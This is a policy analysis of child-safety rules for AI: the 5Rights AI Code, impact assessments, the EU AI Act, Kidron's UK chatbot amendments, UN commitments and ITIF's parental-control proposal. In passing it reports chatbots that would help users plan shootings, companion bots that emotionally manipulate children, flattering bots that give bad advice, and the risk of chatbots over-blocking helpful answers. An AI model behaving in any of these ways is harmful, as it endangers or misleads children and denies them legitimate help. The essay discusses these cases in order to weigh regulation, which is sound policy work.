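5Rights matches safeguards to risk, not to the size of the organisation. A start-up with an image generator must prevent users from making child sexual abuse images as thoroughly as a large company would. An organisation that can't meet the criteria, even for lack of resources, must narrow the system so that it no longer affects children, or not build it. It must also abandon a system that depends on data whose risks it cannot sufficiently reduce. If testing before launch reveals serious problems, it may have to delay or cancel the launch, and it must redesign or retire a running system that falls below the criteria.

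The principle is sound, because a small company can harm a child as much as a large one can, but the practical burden is heavy. Although 5Rights says it kept the procedure simple enough for small firms and lets them share out the roles, a start-up with three employees would still have to cover twelve areas of responsibility and consult children.

The rule could also lead teams to exclude children, since that may be the cheapest way to comply. Those children would lose access to a game or study aid that might have helped them. When a team retires a service, it must assess what children will lose. The AI Code sets no similar task for a team that excludes children from the start, although the criterion on children's rights could cover it.

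### Other impact assessments

The AI Code builds on an older tool, the child rights impact assessment. Mukherjee, Pothong and Livingstone (2021) traced its history in *Child Rights Impact Assessment* for the Digital Futures Commission, a research project whose commissioners included Kidron. The idea of a "child impact statement" goes back to 1987. Governments first used such assessments for laws, budgets and policies. Advocates later extended them to businesses, which have a responsibility to respect human rights under UN principles adopted in 2011.

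There is no single model, but Mukherjee and colleagues describe eight typical steps. The assessor starts with a set of core questions about children's rights, checks whether the proposal needs a full assessment and finds out what information is available. The assessor next gathers evidence, consults children and analyses the likely effects, good and bad. The last steps are to advise the decision-maker on what to change, set out how to monitor the results and publish a report that children can understand.

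In 2024, the Council of Europe, an intergovernmental human rights organisation, adopted a broader method called HUDERIA as non-binding guidance. It covers the effects of AI on human rights, democracy and the rule of law for people of all ages. Its users analyse the context, consult people the system may affect, rate the possible harms and plan how to reduce them. The ratings reflect how severe, likely and reversible a harm is, and how many people it affects. 5Rights lists HUDERIA as compatible with the AI Code.

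| | What it examines | Who assesses | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Code | Risks to children from an AI system, from planning to retirement | The organisation's own team, with executive approval | The executives; publishing the launch review is best practice |
| Child rights impact assessment | Good and bad effects of a policy or product on children's rights | Usually the government body or company responsible | The public, through a child-friendly report |
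| HUDERIA | Risks from an AI system to human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Usually the public body or company responsible | No binding duty to publish; national rules may add one |

The AI Code is stronger than a child rights impact assessment in that it requires executives to sign their names and specifies when they must stop, but it is weaker on publication. It also leaves out the benefits of AI, which 5Rights welcomes but treats separately, so teams have no set way to weigh a product's benefits to children against its risks. The AI Code has teams assign a level of risk without providing a scale, whereas HUDERIA gives assessors more help with grading a harm.

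### Adoption, and what developers say

The 5Rights web page for the AI Code lists contributors but no organisation that has adopted the Code. There appears to be no published trial or outcome study yet of whether products designed this way are safer for children. UNICEF, the UN children's agency, did more to try out its own guidance on AI. Eight organisations used it in 2021, and UNICEF published a case study of each, according to *How to design AI for children* (Pauwels, 2021).

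*Global developers' insights into Child Rights by Design* (Pothong and Livingstone, 2025) provides the best available evidence on whether companies could follow the AI Code. It draws on interviews with 36 developers and seven academics or child rights experts in 15 countries. The first 19 interviews, in Europe and North America, were part of research that 5Rights funded. The other 24 extended the work to other regions for the UN Development Programme. The interviews covered digital products in general and took place before the AI Code came out, so they do not test it.

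Most interviewees knew little about children's rights or the existing guidance. Many said that designing for those rights was expensive, and a developer in Kenya said it also took time. The head of a German social media start-up planned to moderate content and check ages by hand until the service approached 500,000 users, because automated tools cost too much. Others described pressure from clients. The founder of a British design agency regretted making repetitive children's content but had rent and wages to pay.

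Pothong and Livingstone recruited people through their professional networks and LinkedIn, and some of the interviewees already designed for children. The sample may therefore be more sympathetic to children's rights than the wider industry, which makes the unfamiliarity more striking. The complaints about cost weaken 5Rights' claim that small firms can manage the procedure, although developers have an obvious interest in making them.

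The developers disagreed about regulation. The co-founder of a design company working in Israel and the United States said that a minority of designers seek out guidance for its own sake, while "the majority just do what they need to do". A Brazilian maker of educational games said that heavy regulation had made children's products unprofitable, so children used products meant for adults. The AI Code partly addresses this objection because it also applies to adult products that affect children, so a company could not escape it simply by leaving the children's market.

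Experience with impact assessments suggests that a voluntary procedure will not spread far by itself. *Child rights impact assessment* (2025), a journal article based on interviews with developers and a review of how technology businesses use the tool, reported many barriers and only partial use. Good practice was most evident where governments had introduced data protection rules, and among telecommunications companies that UNICEF and others had lobbied. In an earlier blog post for the Digital Futures Commission, Livingstone and Pothong had left open whether regulation would be needed to make such assessments a requirement. The later findings suggest that, for most companies, regulation would probably be needed.

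## What 5Rights has sought from lawmakers, and what it got

5Rights has also put much of its effort into changing the law. It proposed amendments to the EU's AI Act in 2021 and organised a joint statement to the UN in 2026. In the UK, Kidron moved her own amendments in the House of Lords, some of which would have created criminal offences.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act bans a few practices and applies most of its other requirements to "high-risk" systems, whose makers must manage risks, test their products and keep records. The European Commission published its draft in April 2021. That December, 5Rights' *Children's Rights and AI Oversight* (2021) proposed article-by-article changes to the draft. The boldest would have made any system "likely to interact with or impact on children" high-risk by default, with "likely" meaning more probable than not.

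| 5Rights' request in 2021 | The Act as adopted in 2024 | Does it apply in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| A ban on exploiting children's vulnerabilities in ways likely to cause physical or psychological harm | A ban on exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation, if significant harm is reasonably likely | Yes, since February 2025 |
| High-risk status for any system likely to interact with or affect children | High-risk status for listed uses, several of them in education | No, postponed to December 2027 |
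| Common specifications on how risk management should consider children | Makers of high-risk systems must consider whether they are likely to harm under-18s | No, postponed to December 2027 |
| Risk assessments in advance to decide which systems are high-risk | Fundamental-rights assessments by some organisations that use high-risk systems | No, postponed to December 2027 |
| A duty to investigate systems that exploit children or violate their rights | A duty to evaluate a system if there is sufficient reason to think it presents a risk, with particular attention to vulnerable groups | Yes, since August 2026 |

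The ban is the closest match to what 5Rights asked for, and on one point its wording is stronger. 5Rights proposed banning systems that exploit children "in order to" distort their behaviour, which suggests a regulator would have to prove intent. The Act covers systems that have this effect, whatever the company intended. But the harm must be "significant", and a feed that keeps a 13-year-old awake for an extra hour each night might not qualify.

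The high-risk uses in education include deciding who gets a school place, evaluating what pupils have learned and watching for cheating in exams. The Act also bans emotion recognition in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. A companion chatbot doesn't become high-risk just because children use it. The fundamental-rights assessment applies mainly to public bodies and private firms that provide public services. A state school that bought an admissions algorithm would have to do one, but a social media company that suggests friends to children would not.

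5Rights' default rule would have been too broad, covering nearly every popular consumer product. Ofcom found that most British children use chatbots, so all the leading ones would have been high-risk, along with most search engines and many games. The rule would have been expensive to enforce and given regulators little guidance on where to look first. The adopted list covers official decisions about children fairly well but is too narrow, because it leaves out most of the commercial products that 5Rights worries about.

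The Commission's draft already required national authorities to evaluate a system they had reason to think was risky. In cases involving children, 5Rights wanted the operator to carry the burden of proof and to give investigators the inside access that the four-step model needs. The adopted article on evaluations does not shift that burden to the operator.

It is hard to tell how much of the final text is due to 5Rights. At a UN internet governance conference in December 2024, Brando Benifei, one of the two MEPs who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, thanked the charity for "extremely useful contributions" during the drafting, according to Digital Watch's *WS #172 Regulating AI and Emerging Risks for Children's Rights* (2024). Benifei did not link 5Rights to any particular provision. Benifei also said that child protection had been completely absent from the Commission's draft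 until Parliament added it. This was an exaggeration, because the draft's stated aims, which 5Rights had quoted in 2021, included protecting children from exploitation, and its article on risk management mentioned children.

The duties on high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them that year. Companies will also need technical standards that explain how to comply. Ansgar Koene, vice-chair of 5Rights, who works on AI policy at the accountancy firm EY, told the same conference that the European standards bodies were rushing to meet their deadline and that few of the standards dealt with children's particular needs. The delay gives the standards bodies more time to correct this, but the Act does not require them to put children first.

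### Kidron's amendments on image generators and chatbots

In the UK, Kidron proposed amendment 209 to the Crime and Policing Bill, a large government bill that was going through the Lords in early 2026. As UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* sets out, the amendment would have required any online service, including a large language model, to assess how likely people were to use it to create AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. If a service regulated under the Online Safety Act found a risk, it would have had to report it to Ofcom within two working days and agree steps to reduce it.

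The Lords rejected the amendment by 145 votes to 121 on 2 March. Labour peers cast 139 of the votes against, and only 11 Conservatives voted for it, according to UK Parliament's record of the division.

The bill did create an offence of making, possessing or supplying a child sexual abuse image generator. *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026), a guide by the law firm Osborne Clarke, explains that the offence targets tools "made or adapted" for the purpose, such as a model retrained on abuse images. Amendment 209 would also have covered general-purpose tools that were not designed for abuse but could be used for it. Makers of those tools would have had to check for that risk before anyone was prosecuted.

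Chatbots presented a different legal problem. According to Osborne Clarke, the Online Safety Act doesn't cover a chatbot unless it lets users share content with each other, searches the web or produces pornography. A companion app in which a child talks only to an invented character could therefore fall outside the Act, while a chatbot that searches the web is covered. Hanson and Levitt (2026), in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*, acknowledged on the government's behalf that the Act applied unevenly.

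Kidron proposed to deal with this through the criminal law. The Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones described her package, in a speech recorded by Hansard, the official report of Parliament's debates, as strict offences for supplying chatbots that produce harmful material, a ban on coercive design and personal liability for senior executives. The clause that the Lords voted on dealt with terrorism and public safety. Hansard's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* gives its text, under which a person would commit an offence by:

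- supplying a chatbot that promotes terrorism or real-world violence, or helps to plan it, threatens national security, or encourages activity that threatens public safety;
- supplying a chatbot without assessing the risk that it will produce such content;
- finding such a risk and failing to act on it before making the chatbot public.

The maximum sentence was five years in prison. Kidron supported the clause with tests by the Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, in which eight out of ten chatbots would help users rehearse shootings or identify targets. The tests did not measure how often people ask for such help. Kidron also spoke about Sewell Setzer, whose mother had come to Parliament on 5 March, and about an unverified anecdote on Reddit that an Alexa device had asked a young girl what she was wearing.

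The Lords passed the clause by 203 votes to 148 on 18 March, as de Wolfe reported for the radio station LBC. It had serious drafting problems. The main offence did not mention intent or carelessness, so a supplier that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have committed a crime if a user found a way round the safeguards. The phrase "activity which threatens public safety" could include much that is legal. The definition of a chatbot covered almost anything that holds a human-like conversation, so a furniture shop could have broken the law by failing to assess whether its customer-service assistant might promote terrorism. Kidron offered to improve the wording with both sides of the House over the following weeks.

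### Why the government wanted a power instead

The government preferred to take a power to extend the Online Safety Act to AI by regulations. David Hanson, the Home Office minister, asked the Lords for "breathing space" to consult and get the details right. There was a reasonable case for this, since Ofcom already enforces the Act and a second regime of criminal offences could have put the same company under two sets of rules. The Lords approved the power the same evening by 83 votes to 64. UK Parliament's record shows that Kidron voted against it.

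Kidron objected first to the power's uncertain scope. Its wording covered any internet service that could generate AI content, but officials had told her they intended to narrow this later and could not guarantee that the final rules would cover generative AI or search. She also said that Parliament would have no oversight of the regulations, which was an overstatement. Parliament would not normally be able to amend them, but it could reject them, as Hanson pointed out.

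Her more important objection was that the power applied only to illegal harms. Suppose a chatbot tells a lonely 14-year-old that it misses her, discourages her from seeing friends and acts hurt when she logs off. It may harm her without producing anything illegal. If the harm becomes serious, her parents have few ways to get help. Kidron noted that Ofcom has no duty to deal with individual complaints, and that the police do not treat a chatbot as a person and so have no perpetrator to pursue.

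She also complained that the power did nothing about enforcement. This is only partly true of the final text, because the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* allows regulations to let Ofcom demand information from AI services and fine them, as it already can with other services. But Ofcom has been slow to use these powers, and Kidron argued that adding duties to a slow system would not speed it up.

Peers made 532 amendments to the bill before it left the Lords, 27 of them, including the chatbot offences, against the government's wishes (House of Commons Library, 2026). The Commons rejected the chatbot offences in April, and the government offered a progress report by the end of the year instead. Kidron told the Lords that she had asked for substance and "been met with process, not action". Hanson replied that they disagreed only about the most effective and enforceable method (Hansard).

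On 16 April Kidron asked the Lords to insist on the amendments and lost by 121 votes to 115, according to UK Parliament. Her side had 88 fewer votes than in March, and the government's side only 27 fewer. Her supporters seem to have stayed away more than they changed their minds. Peers are often reluctant to keep defying the elected House, which may explain some of the absences.

The bill became law on 29 April. The government does not have to make the chatbot regulations, but it must report on its progress towards them by 31 December 2026, unless it lays a draft before Parliament first. In September Lisa Nandy, the secretary of state responsible for online safety, promised a law requiring major technology platforms to build protections against nude images into children's devices. She did not mention chatbots in her statement, recorded in Hansard's *Online Safety* (2026).

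The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act, also passed on 29 April, may cover some of the harms that Kidron's opponents left out. It allows ministers to restrict children's access to online services or to particular features. Osborne Clarke notes that the government's consultation, which closed in May, asked about minimum ages, time limits and limits on features for chatbots. Such regulations could cover a chatbot that manipulates children without breaking any law. They could also shut children out of useful services, which Kidron's approach of regulating the supplier was partly meant to avoid.

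### Ten measures for the UN

5Rights made broader demands at the UN, where nobody could enact them directly. In July 2026 governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum open to every member state. 5Rights' *100 organisations call for mandatory safety testing of AI used by children* announced a joint statement whose supporters included Save the Children and Amnesty International. The number of organisations and experts behind it later passed 120. Its full text, which one signatory published as CRIN's *The inaugural Global Dialogue on AI Governance must deliver for children*, asks states to pass and enforce laws that provide for:

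1. proof before launch that systems affecting children are safe and respect their rights;
2. a ban on manipulative design, and strict limits on using children's data to train AI;
3. accountability for companies whose products infringe children's rights;
4. an end to unlawful digital surveillance, particularly in commercial settings, education and care;
5. regulatory oversight throughout a system's life;
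6. no weaker protection in some countries, or for some kinds of AI, that companies could exploit;
7. explanations of a service's terms that children and parents can understand;
8. prompt and effective remedies;
9. a role for children in how AI is designed and governed;
10. education about what AI can do, where it fails and how companies profit from it.

The most ambitious demand is that companies show a product is safe before launch, rather than leaving a regulator to find harm afterwards. Before release, the company would carry out a child rights impact assessment and deal with the risks it found, and someone independent would confirm the result.

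The statement does not define "safe" or name who would decide. It is also unclear which updates would need a new certificate, since a company may update a chatbot every few weeks. Some dangers, such as emotional dependence, may appear only after months of use, so a test long enough to detect them would expose children to a product not yet shown to be safe. Regulators could still require shorter tests for known dangers, such as whether a chatbot encourages self-harm. Those tests would be much easier to enforce than a general promise of safety.

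The ban on manipulative design covers "anthropomorphic chatbots", meaning those that imitate people, until companies can show that they respect children's rights and safety. Read literally, the text applies the same exception to AI used to generate child sexual abuse material, which is surely a drafting error. The treatment of chatbots is deliberate and close to a ban, since nearly every popular chatbot imitates human conversation to some degree and the text does not specify how much imitation is allowed.

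5Rights says none of this creates new obligations, because governments have already accepted the same duties under the Convention and later UN commitments. 5Rights is right that states must protect children from companies, but the Convention lets states choose how, so a government could accept that duty and still reject approval before launch.

### What the UN meeting produced

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, took up part of the demand on the opening day. In *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, he called for an AI Child Safety Pledge with three rules. Companies should not deploy a system that children can access unless it has child-specific safety testing and independent oversight. They should not allow AI to generate sexual images of children, and should detect, report and remove any that appear. When a child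 shows signs of distress, the system should stop and connect the child to a person who can help.

At a press conference that day, an AFP journalist asked whether the pledge was ready for governments to endorse. The officials talked about protecting children but did not answer the question, according to the automatic transcript in the UN's *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

The next day France, Spain and UNICEF launched a coalition for children's rights in the age of AI, with support from 17 member states and the EU. UNICEF's *Coalition launched to advance children's rights in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes commitments to promote safe AI, share evidence, write practical guidance and listen to children. It mentions no binding duties, deadlines or penalties. The meeting's formal outcome was a summary by its two chairs, not an agreement between states. Protecting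 children was a recurring theme in it, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* (2026). Governments will return to the subject in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

5Rights' *Leaders recommit to protecting children's rights at first UN AI Summit* calls the new commitments "a direct outcome" of its advocacy. The timing is consistent with that claim, and Guterres's rule on testing closely resembles the joint statement. But UNICEF's announcement does not mention 5Rights, and Guterres credited the UN, member states and "others". The charity probably helped to put the subject on the agenda, but the public record does not show that the coalition needed its help to form.

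### The case for parental controls

A month later the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank, argued for a very different approach in Alex Ambrose's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026). The paper is about American bills and does not discuss 5Rights, but several of its criticisms apply to proposals by 5Rights and Kidron.

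Ambrose wants parents to be able to mark a device as a child's when they set it up. Apps and websites with age-restricted content would have to check for that mark and block the child from the content, and adults would not have to prove their age. Parents would also get controls over time limits, privacy, content and flattering language. Companies would have to respond properly to signs that a child was suicidal. Ambrose opposes age checks for everyone because they collect personal information and exclude adults without identity documents. It also opposes bans, because children get round them and lose support that is available at any hour.

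The criticism of age checks mostly does not apply to 5Rights. The joint statement does not call for them, and the AI Code lets a company protect every user to the highest standard instead of finding out who is a child. The criticism of bans is more relevant, because the joint statement would keep human-like chatbots away from children until companies had proved them safe. A company that kept offering one to adults would probably need a way to tell adults from children, which raises the problem of age checks again.

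Ambrose's best argument is that if a law tells companies to prevent "harm" without defining it, they may block anything risky, including helpful conversations about mental health or sexuality. "Safe and rights-respecting" is open to the same objection, as was Kidron's offence of encouraging activity that threatens public safety. 5Rights can answer that the Convention gives children a right to information, so a proper assessment would count excessive blocking as a failure. Still, a company that could be prosecuted for its chatbot's answers but not its refusals would have good reason to block too much.

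ITIF also warns that people click past warning labels, which adds to the doubts about the AI Code's remedy for the homework chatbot.

The main disagreement is over whether parents or companies should be responsible for protecting children from harmful features. Ambrose describes AI companions that become "sad" or distant when a user fails to log in, and regards this as a harmful use of rewards. ITIF would give parents a switch to turn such features off, while 5Rights would stop companies from offering them to children at all. The charity does not appear to have answered ITIF directly, but the joint statement had already argued that parents and children should not have to manage risks that companies build into their products.

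5Rights has the stronger case here. Parental controls help children whose parents know about them, understand them and have time to use them, and the children most at risk may be the least likely to have such parents. Ambrose partly concedes this by warning against giving parents logs of their children's chats, since some parents do not have their children's interests at heart. Ambrose also defends flattering chatbots by citing research that users prefer them even when they give bad advice. That finding is worrying, because a child who enjoys bad advice is unlikely to complain about it or ask a parent to turn it off.

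The two sides agree more about children in crisis than their rhetoric suggests. Ambrose supports laws like California's, which requires companion chatbots to refer suicidal users to crisis services and requires operators to report each year how often this happens. Guterres calls for much the same in his third rule. Legislators could adopt such a requirement without first deciding whether chatbots should need approval before launch, and a regulator could test whether companies complied.
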